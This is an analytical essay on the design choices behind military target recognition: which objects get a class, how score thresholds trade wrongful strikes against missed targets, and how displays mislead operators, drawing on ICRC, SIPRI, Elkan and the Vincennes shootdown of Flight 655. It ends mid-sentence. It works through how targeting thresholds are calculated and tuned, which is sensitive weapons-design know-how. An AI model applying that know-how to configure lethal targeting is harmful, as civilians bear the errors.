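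An operator using a decision-support system, with a clear video picture and enough time, might notice the red cross and reject the label, whereas a score of 84% might be enough for an autonomous weapon system to start an attack.

Now suppose the vehicle really is a military truck, and a fighter climbs out and raises both hands in surrender. The classifier has no class for people, so the label stays the same. The truck may still be a lawful target, but the law forbids attacking the fighter beside it, and the operator cannot tell from the label that anyone is there.

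Adding a "none of these" class would help, but developers would have to train it on examples, and no set of examples can cover everything that is not a military vehicle. They could instead score each class separately, so that an ambulance could score low on all three. They would then need to choose a threshold for rejecting an object and a way to display the result. Neither method is completely reliable, because software can give a high score to an object unlike any in its training data.

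Moyes has several objections to weapons that hold fire when they detect a protected object, such as an ambulance. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but a list of protected things puts the burden on civilians to look like something on the list. Ambulances vary, and their markings may be hard to see. Fighters who learn that a red cross stops an attack may misuse it. Commanders might also attack in places they would otherwise have avoided, because they expect the weapon to spare ambulances.

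These are mainly objections to relying on the extra class. Moyes accepts that a ship's missile defences might reasonably stop firing when an aircraft crosses their line of fire, provided the crew supervises them no less closely. An ambulance class could be useful on the same terms, if commanders plan each attack as though the system might fail to recognise an ambulance.

### Evidence of bias

Missing classes and uneven data can put some groups at greater risk than others. SIPRI's 2025 report uses "bias" to mean an unintended, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people. It identifies two main ways such bias can harm civilians.

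The software may mistake civilians for targets. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) imagine a system whose designers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Another system might classify groups of armed men as targets when they are hunting or celebrating. SIPRI adds that software might interpret shouting, or a failure to respond, as hostile when the person has a psychosocial, intellectual or sensory impairment.

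The software may also miss some civilians entirely. If the training images include few people in wheelchairs, a decision-support system that estimates how many civilians are near a target may not count them. A system that uses phone activity to estimate civilian presence will undercount people without phones. The commander then receives an estimate of expected harm that is too low, and the uncounted people do not appear anywhere on the screen.

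These examples are plausible, but they are not measurements. The measured errors that Blanchard and Bruun cite come from civilian systems, such as recruitment software that rejected qualified women and facial recognition that worked less well for people with darker skin. Their paper is based on a literature review and interviews. SIPRI's later report drew on published work, five expert interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical weapons. Neither study tested a military system, so neither shows how often targeting software makes such mistakes or which groups they harm most.

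The civilian findings are good evidence that software trained on uneven data can perform unevenly. They are much weaker evidence of how large the problem is in a given weapon, or even of who is at risk. A facial recognition result about skin colour may not apply to an infrared camera on a drone, because the camera does not record skin colour in the same way. The camera could have other weaknesses, and finding them would require testing it in the places where an armed force means to use it, and on the people there.

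SIPRI cites one relevant measurement, which is of a population rather than a machine. People with disabilities make up around 16% of the population in peacetime, but their share can rise to 30% during conflict. A system trained on pre-war data could therefore become less suitable as the war goes on, even if its software stays the same.

Bruun and Bo point out that a more representative dataset requires more information about local people, which may mean more surveillance and less privacy. Developers would be reducing people's privacy to lower the risk of misidentification, and those people might not agree to this if asked. Bruun and Bo prefer to limit autonomous weapons to situations that do not require judgments about human activity, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians.

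### Profiles for people

The most disputed question is whether an autonomous weapon should have a profile for people at all. According to Al-Monitor (2026), experts in August 2026 knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people before armed forces develop them, as states did with blinding lasers.

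The ICRC's legal argument focuses on people who have just ceased to be lawful targets. A soldier who puts down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor data as one who is about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical help. The person who activates the weapon cannot assess these situations because they have not happened yet. The ICRC argues that an armed force using such weapons on a large scale might in effect leave no survivors, which the law prohibits.

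The ICRC notes that states disagree on what a white flag means, which complicates Heller's hope that machines will learn to recognise one. Belgium and France are among the states that take it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. Participants in SIPRI's workshop considered an imaginary munition that would hold fire if it detected a person with their arms above their head. Several objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures, and surrender is rare enough that training data may contain few examples of it.

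Heller's comparison with real soldiers still applies, because soldiers misread gestures too. Devitt accepts that systems may eventually reason about many aspects of distinction faster and more comprehensively than people. Another possibility is to use the weapons only where no civilians are present. Moyes considers a rule of this kind but finds it weak, because it does not protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

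Article 36 also objects on moral grounds that such weapons reduce people to data points and kill them on that basis. The ICRC's legal case depends more on the limits of current technology, and would be much weaker if a weapon could reliably recognise surrender and injury. Nobody has yet published evidence that a weapon can do this in combat.

States have not accepted the prohibition. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC complains that the draft text before the UN talks in August contained no ban on targeting people. Negotiators had also removed an earlier provision that would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed wording to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people.

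Reuters (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new legally binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) lists Israel with them as opposing binding commitments at the November conference. Their objection to binding rules in general extends to a treaty ban on profiles for people, but does not commit them to building weapons with such profiles.

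Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, which gives some support to the claim that it is enough. But Moyes observes that humanitarian law does not explicitly prohibit using age, race or gender to identify combatants in an international armed conflict. Moyes thinks such markers alone would probably not satisfy the law, but expects some people would argue otherwise. Without a clearer rule, each state would decide for itself what its weapons may treat as a sign that someone is a combatant.

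Banning profiles for people would also leave some urgent concerns about autonomous weapons unresolved, as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) accepts. A weapon with a profile for trucks, for example, can still kill everyone inside a truck.

### Which of these choices are political

Some choices about sensing are not political under the four-question test. Engineers' values should make little difference when they need software to tell apart two models of enemy tank and the attack would be the same either way. The choices below are political because people with different values could reasonably disagree about them and because each one moves risk from one group to another.

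| Choice | Who bears the risk | Does the law settle it? | Can the operator see and reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a colour camera | People whose protective markings only that camera would show | No, although attackers must take feasible precautions | The operator may know about it but cannot restore the missing data |
| Omitting ambulances or "none of these" from the classes | Patients, medics and anyone in a vehicle that resembles a military one | Only partly: it protects ambulances but does not prescribe classes | Usually not |
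| Deciding what counts as a "fighter" when labelling | Civilians who resemble fighters, or troops facing fighters whom the software misses | Only partly: it presumes civilian status in doubt but sets no numerical standard | No |
| Choosing which places and people the data cover | Groups with few examples, or people whom developers put under surveillance to get more | Only partly, through the duty of constant care | No |
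| Including a profile for people | Civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering; without one, perhaps the troops who must fight instead | States disagree | Only by not activating the weapon against people |

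## Where the threshold for a target is set

Someone has to decide how high an object's score must be before a target-recognition system acts on it. If this decision threshold is 0.80, the system treats a vehicle that scores 0.83 as a "target" but not one that scores 0.79, although the evidence about the two is almost the same.

At a lower threshold, the system detects more real targets but also mistakes more other objects for targets. A higher threshold has the opposite effect. A better sensor may reduce both kinds of error, but with the same sensor and software, reducing false positives increases false negatives.

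In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2005), Kish, Jacques and Pachter of the US Air Force Institute of Technology calculated this trade-off for a munition that searches an area and attacks without further human input. In their model, a sensor that recognises half of the real targets also mistakes about 1% of false targets for real ones. Lowering the threshold until the sensor recognises 90% of real targets raises that error rate to about 8%.

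Kish and colleagues' main example is a munition that can attack only once, in an area with one real target and an average of 25 false ones. The threshold that gives the best chance of hitting the real target, 54%, also gives a 32% chance of hitting a false one. Even a planner with no concern for bystanders would not set a lower threshold, because the munition would too often be used up on a false target before it reached the real one. If the planner caps the chance of a false attack at 20%, the chance of hitting the real target falls to 48%. Kish and colleagues leave this cap to "the designer or mission planner", and their mathematics gives no reason to prefer 20% to 5%. The model also does not distinguish between kinds of false target, such as wooden decoys and school buses.

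The engineers then let the threshold change during the flight. Without a cap, the best strategy is to be selective at first and accept weaker evidence as the search nears its end, which they call a "go for broke" tactic. A bus that the munition passes late in its flight would have less protection than one it passes early, solely because of the timing. In their example, varying the threshold improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4%.

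### A threshold from two costs

A general way to choose a threshold is to assign each mistake a cost, meaning a number for how bad it would be, and then take the action with the lower expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the mathematics for any decision between two classes. In a simplified version, correct decisions have zero cost, *p* is the probability that the object is a target, and *C* is the cost of a mistake.

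- Attacking is a mistake if the object is not a target, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*(false positive).
- Holding fire is a mistake if the object is a target, so its expected cost is *p* × *C*(false negative).

The threshold, *p\**, is the probability at which the two expected costs are equal:

(1 − *p\**) × *C*(false positive) = *p\** × *C*(false negative)

Solving for *p\** gives:

*p\** = *C*(false positive) / [*C*(false positive) + *C*(false negative)]

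If a wrongful strike counts four times as much as a missed target, the threshold *p\** is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80. If it counts 19 times as much, *p\** is 19 / (19 + 1), or 0.95. The German Ethical AI Demonstrator, which simulates a decision-support system, shows one vehicle with an 83% probability of being a particular Russian air defence system. The same sensor data therefore put the vehicle above the first threshold and below the second. At a ratio of four to one, attacking has an expected loss of 0.17 × 4 = 0.68, which is less than the 0.83 for holding fire. At 19 to one, the expected loss from attacking rises to 0.17 × 19 = 3.23.

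The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful strike is relative to a missed target, so that ratio can be calculated from the threshold. If scores are true probabilities, anyone who sets a threshold of 0.90 acts as though a wrongful strike were nine times as bad as a missed target, and at 0.99 the ratio is 99 to one. A commander who approves a threshold commits to such a ratio, even if they would refuse to state one.

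Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which in effect sets the threshold at 0.5. A developer who keeps this default still makes a choice, which is to treat killing the people in a misidentified vehicle as no worse than letting a target go.

The costs are easy to get wrong because, as Elkan warns, people often measure them from different starting points. Elkan gives the example of a published table of loan costs that made no economic sense for this reason. For a weapon, the harm from holding fire is only the extra harm that results from not attacking now. This may be much less than all the harm an enemy launcher could ever do, especially if the unit will have another chance in ten minutes.

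The harm from an error can also differ from case to case. A bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of the payment, so large and small payments need different thresholds. Similarly, a wrongful strike on a bus with forty passengers is worse than one on a truck with only a driver, but the sensor may not show who is inside.

### When targets are rare

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common targets are, known as the base rate. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 20 of them are targets. The software recognises 95% of targets and raises a false alarm for 2% of other vehicles. It will flag 19 of the 20 targets and about 20 of the other 980 vehicles, so around half of its alerts will be false even though both error rates seem low.

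If 200 of the vehicles were targets, the same software would give 190 true alerts and 16 false ones. If only two were targets, it would give about two true alerts and 20 false ones. An operator who learned to trust the alerts in the first weeks of a war, when targets were plentiful, could be badly wrong to trust them later.

The base rate also affects what a single score means. Developers often train software on equal numbers of targets and other objects, and Elkan considers this reasonable if they do not know how common targets will be. In software trained this way, a score of 0.83 corresponds to odds of about 4.9 to 1 that the object is a target. But in the area with 20 targets there are 49 other vehicles for each target, so the odds fall to 4.9 to 49, or a probability of about 9%.

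Elkan's formula for this correction requires an estimate of the new base rate and assumes that targets and other vehicles look as they did in the training data. An enemy who hides vehicles or puts out decoys can undermine both.

A threshold approved for one place may therefore be unsuitable for another. Under Kish and colleagues' formulas, doubling the number of false targets from 25 to 50 would raise the chance of a false attack from 20% to about 35% if the threshold stayed the same. A planner who had capped that chance at 20% for open country would exceed the cap by sending the same munition to a place with more false targets.

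### What the number may not measure

All these calculations assume that scores are calibrated, meaning that about 83 of every 100 objects with a score of 0.83 are targets, but many scores are not calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, usually gives scores too close to 0 or 1, although it tends to rank objects in the right order. Engineers can compensate by using test data to find which raw score corresponds to the probability they want. For a weapon, they would need data from the area where a unit will use it, with each object reliably identified, and such data may not exist before the fighting starts.

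Even a calibrated score may give the probability that an object has certain features rather than the probability that it is a lawful target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) compares two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches for the emissions of hostile air defence radars, so the feature it detects is also the one that defines its target. The SPICE-250, a guided munition with automatic target recognition, matches camera images to features it has learned for a type of target. These features are proxies, so the value of a match depends on how closely they are linked to what makes the object a lawful target.

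Suppose software is 95% sure that a vehicle is a certain model of utility truck, but only four in five trucks of that model in the area are in military use. If no other kind of vehicle there is a lawful target, the probability that this one is lawful to attack is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The vehicle would meet a threshold of 0.95 applied to the software's score, but would not meet even a threshold of 0.80 applied to the probability that it is a lawful target.

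The cost ratio raises a different problem, because it puts civilian deaths and missed targets on one scale. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, accept that this is an ethical judgment as well as a military one. The three US Air Force officers divide a decision into four steps: listing the options, defining the possible results, estimating the probability of each result and assigning it a value. They would give the first three steps mostly to machines and reserve the last for people.

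They suggest that commanders assign points to outcomes and check whether they accept the implications. A commander who gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet should be indifferent between destroying one carrier with no losses and destroying two carriers at the loss of two jets. If the commander strongly prefers one of these outcomes, the points are wrong.

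This exercise can reveal inconsistent values, but it cannot show that the values are right, as DeWees and colleagues acknowledge. It is also easier to defend for jets than for bystanders, who belong to nobody's force and have not agreed to the values the commander assigns. Some people would reject the scale because they think no military gain can make up for knowingly accepting a certain rate of wrongful killing. They can still use the formula to find the ratio a proposed threshold implies, and then object to it.

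### The rule on doubt

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes.

The cost formula contains no such presumption. If a missed target were four times as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold would fall to 0.20, and a weapon would attack vehicles that were probably civilian. This reasoning is unobjectionable in commerce. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The doubt rule limits how far armed forces can apply the same reasoning to people who may be civilians, in effect by setting a minimum threshold.

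States disagree about where the floor is. Sari lists several national standards:

- The United Kingdom gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial".
- Norway permits an attack only if the person or object is more likely than not a lawful target.
- France and Spain require "reasonable certainty".
- The United States requires an honest belief in good faith, which cannot rest on mere speculation.

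Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number, anything above 0.5. Under a much stricter ICRC commentary, even slight doubt obliges attackers to seek more information, but many lawyers consider this unrealistic in war. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan, finds general agreement that the presumption exists and that attackers do not need absolute conviction, but little agreement beyond that. It cites one state that weighs any remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking, which comes close to the cost formula.

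Since 2023, the American military's manual on the law of war has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* explains. This rule is hard to apply. A lawyer writing in the same series complained that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that legal advisers could not say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. A programmer has to express that certainty as a number, and cannot discuss the particular case with the commander as a legal adviser can.

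Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against treating the required certainty as one particular threshold, partly because armed forces don't choose targets that way. Sari agrees and calls the search for a fixed threshold "misconceived", because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk that a misidentification would create. This objection applies to using one number for every attack more than to the formula, whose threshold also changes with the stakes.

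The ICRC argues that deciding whether someone is a civilian requires contextual, qualitative assessments that cannot be reduced to formulae or numerical values in a target profile. Sari replies that the doubt rule prescribes what must happen when the information is too weak, but not who or what must apply the standard. On this reading, a system that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold complies with the rule, provided a reasonable commander would accept that threshold. Sari adds that, other things being equal, the law requires people to take part if they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine.

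Sari's reply is convincing for a hostile radar, where there is little to interpret beyond its emissions, but much less convincing for a person. A low score can make a weapon hold fire, but only if the software detects the reasons for doubt. If a fighter's gesture of surrender does not lower the score, the threshold does not protect that fighter, however high it is.

### Proportionality needs more than a threshold

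A decision threshold concerns whether the object is a target, but proportionality also depends on the attack's other effects. If an enemy truck is parked beside a crowded clinic, software could identify the truck with complete certainty, and it would pass any threshold. Attacking it could still be unlawful if the expected civilian harm were excessive.

Designers also cannot solve this by adding a fixed limit on civilian deaths, because the expected harm and the military advantage depend on the particular attack and can change within minutes. Destroying a truck carrying missiles to a launcher may offer a large advantage in the morning and almost none after the launcher has gone. Depending on where it is set, a fixed limit might rule out a lawful attack in the morning or permit an unlawful one later.

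The ICRC wants users to assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon. This is realistic only under strict limits on targets, area and duration. Sari argues that nobody can complete the assessment at activation, because it requires a specific target and the weapon has not yet selected one. On this view, an armed force has three options. It can send sensor data back to a person, which slows the attack. It can have the machine judge proportionality, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or it can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes the weapon less useful and may not protect all civilian property.

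Breaking off an attack requires a separate threshold for the probability that a civilian is present, and it should be low because missing a civilian is worse than breaking off needlessly. If it is 19 times as bad, the weapon should break off once that probability reaches 1 / (1 + 19), or 0.05. A designer who used 0.95 for both thresholds would produce a weapon that required a 95% probability to identify a truck as a target, but continued its attack when there was a 90% probability that civilians were standing next to the truck.

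### Santoro's case for deciding in advance

Someone must choose how to balance the errors, either the people who design and approve a system or the operator who faces a particular target. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argued in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute that the choice must be made at the design stage and follow from doctrine, rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability.

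Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. The van might be carrying explosives or groceries. The usual argument is that only a person at the scene can interpret its movements, timing and departures from local habits. Santoro replies that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, developers can in principle include them in a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition distorted by stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for killing someone.

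Santoro gives a similar answer to the objection that combat is too varied for any training data. A situation too new for a model trained on extensive data will probably also be too hard for one person under extreme time pressure, so novelty is a reason for settled rules. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, but they would not second-guess each decision.

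Responsibility would extend to engineers and procurement officials as well as commanders. Santoro would apply the distinctions that military justice already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known failure would bear more responsibility than one who followed established procedures in good faith.

The argument is partly right about timing, because someone has to set an autonomous weapon's threshold before launch. Deciding in advance also lets senior officials discuss the balance calmly, and prevents two crews from applying different standards to similar vans because one crew is more frightened.

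The reply about novelty is weaker. Santoro assumes that the operator has no more information than the system, but a soldier at a checkpoint may know that there is a wedding down the road. A person who does not understand a situation can also wait or ask, whereas a classifier may give a high score to something unfamiliar. Experiments would be needed to show whether operators would catch such errors, and the essay presents none.

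Santoro also expects more from doctrine and law than they currently provide. "Substantial doubt" and "reasonable certainty" do not specify how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If a ministry gives its contractor only these phrases, an engineer will have to turn them into a threshold such as 0.80 or 0.95. The balance between the errors will then have been decided beforehand, but not by an accountable official.

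Critics of systems like the German demonstrator say that such thresholds are arbitrary. If a busy street contains dozens of vehicles, the display has to leave most of them out, and developers or operators choose a cut-off that seems appropriate. Their choice also affects which mistakes the operator will make. A low threshold puts more false targets on the screen, and automation bias may lead the operator to accept them. If the threshold is high, the display leaves out real targets, and the operator may not look for anything the software has not highlighted.

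A threshold is arbitrary if nobody can explain the number, as when a default of 0.5 is left unchanged, but some thresholds are better justified than others. Once someone has stated, as a ratio, how bad a false identification is compared with a missed target, and has checked the scores against conditions in the area, the threshold can be calculated. The ratio is still a judgment, but people can give reasons for it and others can dispute them.

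The legal objection that every attack is different weakens Santoro's position more, at least if "prior" means "permanent". But advance decisions can be adjustable. DeWees and colleagues would let systems act at machine speed using values that people had entered beforehand and that commanders could still adjust. For instance, a ministry could set a minimum threshold and let commanders raise it near a town, but not lower it. This would keep Santoro's consistency where it protects civilians most, though each attack would still need its own proportionality judgment.

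### Displaying, recommending and engaging

Much of the disagreement about the right threshold disappears once designers separate three uses of a score: displaying an object, recommending it as a target, and engaging it. A mistake has different consequences in each case. The ratios below, which weigh one kind of error against the other, are invented, but the formula converts them into thresholds in the usual way.

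| Use of the score | Result of a false positive | Result of a false negative | Cost ratio, false positive to false negative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying | A cluttered screen and wasted attention | The operator may never learn that the object is there | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| Recommending | The operator may approve a wrongful strike | The operator has to find the target unaided | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
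| Engaging | The weapon strikes the wrong object | The target escapes or attacks | 19 to 1 | 0.95 |

With these settings, a decision-support system would display a vehicle that scored 0.83 and recommend it as a target, but an autonomous weapon system would not fire on it. The threshold for a recommendation can be lower only because a person is supposed to check the result. If operators approve nearly everything the software proposes, a recommendation has almost the same consequences as an engagement, and its threshold should be almost as high.

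Some weapons use a single threshold for all three purposes. In the munition that Kish and colleagues modelled, classifying an object as a target also authorises the attack. Problems can also arise when a unit reuses old software for a new purpose. A threshold of 0.20 may be sensible for flagging vehicles that an analyst should check. If the unit later connects the same alerts to a weapon without changing the threshold, it will attack at a level of certainty that someone chose for flagging vehicles to an analyst.

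## What the screen shows and leaves out

Designers also have to decide what to show with each object that scores high enough to appear on the display. They can add a name, a percentage, a picture, a date or a warning, but each item takes up screen space and the operator's attention. These choices influence what the operator of a decision-support system decides, and whether the supervisor of an autonomous weapon system notices a mistake in time to stop it.

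### An 83% identification

The Ethical AI Demonstrator is a useful case because its makers designed its display to support ethical decisions and published what it looks like. It simulates a decision-support system for the Future Combat Air System, a European project to replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from 2040. Airbus contracted Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, and the company DMI Solutions to develop it alongside former fighter pilots and an expert commission, according to FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*. They hoped to lay the foundations for certifying the future system and approving it on ethical grounds.

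In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, Koch (2022), the institute's chief scientist, wanted operators to make balanced and conscious decisions about using weapons, rather than confirm a recommendation simply because they trusted the software. Users of the demonstrator would try the same task with and without AI, under realistic stress. An optional dialogue would let them magnify the image, see which sensor's data had been decisive, and check the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may attack.

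FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), a set of slides for a meeting in Berlin, describes the operator's task. A drone flies ahead of the main force to look for the SA-22, a Russian truck-mounted air defence system. The operator has to assess as many vehicles as possible before the enemy detects the drone and shoots it down. This is difficult because an SA-22 crew can hide its weapons under a tarpaulin, and many civilian and friendly military trucks look similar.

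The slides show four vehicles with scores of 70%, 83%, 62% and 65%. A panel gives details of the one with 83%.

| On the panel | What it makes easier to notice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "SA22 (83%)" | The type that the software favours, and its score | The next most likely type, and how reliable the score is for trucks in this area |
| "Radar" and "Cannon", marked on an enlarged picture | Parts of the vehicle that a person can look at | Whether they really are a radar and a cannon, and which other vehicles have similar parts |
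| A tick beside "RoE" (rules of engagement) | That the vehicle has passed a check | Which rules the check covered |
| A tick beside "SIGINT" (signals intelligence) | That intercepted signals seem to support the identification | What the signal was, how old it is and whether it came from this vehicle |
| Buttons including "Confirm", "Reject", "Review" and "Investigate" | That the operator can do more than say yes or no | How long a review will take |

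The tick for the rules of engagement is the easiest item to misread. Koch expects software to check only the rules that engineers can turn into algorithms, and gives proportionality as an example of a principle they can't encode this way. The tick can therefore mean only that the software found no breach of the rules it could check, but a hurried operator may think it means the attack is lawful. A clearer panel might list "target type: permitted", "location: permitted" and "civilian harm: not assessed".

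The labels on the main buttons also changed, from "Engage" and "Ignore" in FCAS Forum's slides from April 2021 to "Confirm" and "Reject" by October. An operator who presses "Engage" is choosing to attack, whereas one who presses "Confirm" may just mean that the identification is correct. "Ignore" also doesn't distinguish an operator who is unsure from one who is certain that the vehicle is harmless.

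### What an explanation explains

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing what a model's output depends on. Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023), in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, describe a later version that uses one such method, LIME. Airbus's recognition software was a black box: they could not use its inner workings to explain its results, so they needed a method that did not rely on them.

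LIME makes many copies of an image with different parts hidden and records how the software's score changes. It then fits a simple model to these results and colours the areas that affected the score most. If the SA-22 score drops sharply whenever a patch on the roof is hidden, that patch stands out on the heatmap.

A heatmap can show an operator that software is scoring a target partly for a bad reason. Suppose the software cannot clearly classify a fishing boat as military or civilian, and the heatmap highlights the boat's harpoon as a reason for the military score. An operator who recognises the harpoon as fishing equipment can discount that part of the evidence.

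A heatmap shows where the software found its evidence but does not explain why that evidence supports the answer. Critics of the demonstrator object that marking a radar and a cannon does not explain how the software recognised them, or why they belong to an SA-22 rather than another military vehicle. An operator who knows what an SA-22's radar looks like can check the marked area, but one who does not has little to compare it with and may find the identification more convincing simply because it comes with an explanation. Releasing the source code and training data would not help most operators, since even specialists cannot follow in detail how a large neural network reaches a result.

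The critics also argue that the demonstrator cannot give operators both speed and understanding. Operators who run most of the available checks on most of the vehicles lose much of the time that automation was supposed to save, while those who skip the checks have to trust the software.

How much time operators lose depends on what they check. Suppose 200 vehicles are in view and an operator needs five seconds to look at each, about 17 minutes in all. The software marks ten vehicles, and a full check of each takes 45 seconds, so checking all ten takes seven and a half minutes. That still saves more than half the time, but it can reveal only false positives. To find targets the software missed, the operator would also have to look at the other 190 vehicles, bringing the total to about 23 minutes, longer than the job would take without the software.

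The demonstrator collects users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report no results from them. Their paper shows that engineers can build such a display, but it does not establish whether heatmaps help operators reject wrong identifications.

### A number or a word

A percentage makes it easy to compare two vehicles, but it can look more objective than it is. Words avoid this false precision but hide differences between vehicles. Koch cites a scale from military reporting in which "possibly" means less than 30%, "likely" means 30% to 90%, and "probable" means more than 90%. The vehicle at 83% would be "likely", but so would one at 31%. An identification with a 31% chance of being right is wrong more than two times in three. Vehicles at 89% and 91% would get different words. Operators who had not learned the scale would probably take "likely" to mean more likely than not.

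A range such as "70–90%" would show that the estimate itself is uncertain. It would also take longer to read, and designers would still have to decide how wide to make it.

Koch acknowledges that a numerical threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in every hundred attacks is acceptable. Replacing the number with a word would make the expected deaths harder for the operator and anyone reviewing the design to see, without reducing them.

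### Labels and symbols

In display tests from 2002, Winters, a human factors engineer supporting a US naval research centre, found that adding relevant information to aircraft symbols improved response times by 40% to 60% in two tasks. Realistic aircraft shapes in a three-dimensional display were harder to search than flat symbols, and the third dimension did not help people estimate altitude. These results favour plain symbols that carry useful data, although a faster response helps only if the aircraft is labelled correctly.

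The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had two wrong or misleading labels for Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner they shot down in 1988. The first was "unidentified assumed hostile", which meant that the crew did not know what the aircraft was but should treat it as hostile. The second was "F-14", a type of fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport from which the airliner took off.

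The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traced the second label to an identification reply. The airliner's transponder sent a code only in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But an operator also received a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought this reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

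The equipment made this mix-up easy. When the operator selected the airliner's symbol, the area that the equipment was querying did not follow the aircraft. The operator had to move that area by hand, and it stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The investigators recommended looking for a way to make the query area follow the selected aircraft.

One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the F-14 label. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the mistake probably made little difference, because the crew would have treated an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft much the same way. If Crowe was right, the more important choice was the earlier decision to have a label for unknown aircraft that presumed hostility.

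### The altitude of Flight 655

The captain and senior officers of the *Vincennes* followed events on four screens, each 42 inches square. These could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, the edges of air corridors and a short text label, but not its altitude in real time. To find the altitude, someone had to look at a small read-out on an individual console.

When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending. The ship's recordings show that it climbed throughout the flight and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

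The coordinator's own read-out would have shown the altitude increasing, so the display does not explain the false report. Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also thought that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which was decreasing. The captain's air defence adviser had a read-out directly in front of him but passed on the report without checking it.

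Senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that altitude alone would have settled the question, since the ship was fighting Iranian boats, the aircraft had not answered warnings and the captain had less than five minutes. Crowe found that the ship's combat system had worked as designed, but still recommended that the large screens show vital data, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the changes after the investigation would include modifying the displays.

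Later accounts put more of the blame on the equipment. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, attributes the accident to a badly designed interface, especially the missing rate of change. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's historical branch, describes another possible cause in *The Fog of War*. In this account, the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, but the computer had since reassigned that number to an American jet. The crew answered correctly that the jet was descending, but the captain was asking about the other aircraft.

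The official investigation ruled out a fault in which two aircraft shared the airliner's number, 4131. This finding does not rule out that the captain used an old number, so it does not settle whether Cox is right.

Cummings claims more than the official evidence supports. The display helps explain why senior officers relied on a spoken report, but not why the report was false, because the correct altitude was available and rising. Still, an arrow on the large screens would have let everyone watching them see that the report was wrong, and the crew could have questioned it without looking away.

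### Showing the contrary evidence

The US Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme on decisions under stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes earlier tests in which experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033 and forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some also kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

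The researchers built a prototype display with an altitude arrow and a replay of each aircraft's path. A panel called "basis for assessment" listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was unknown, and what a commander had to assume to accept the assessment. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming that it was armed. The commander could then send a friendly aircraft to check.

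A similar panel for Flight 655 might have looked like this:

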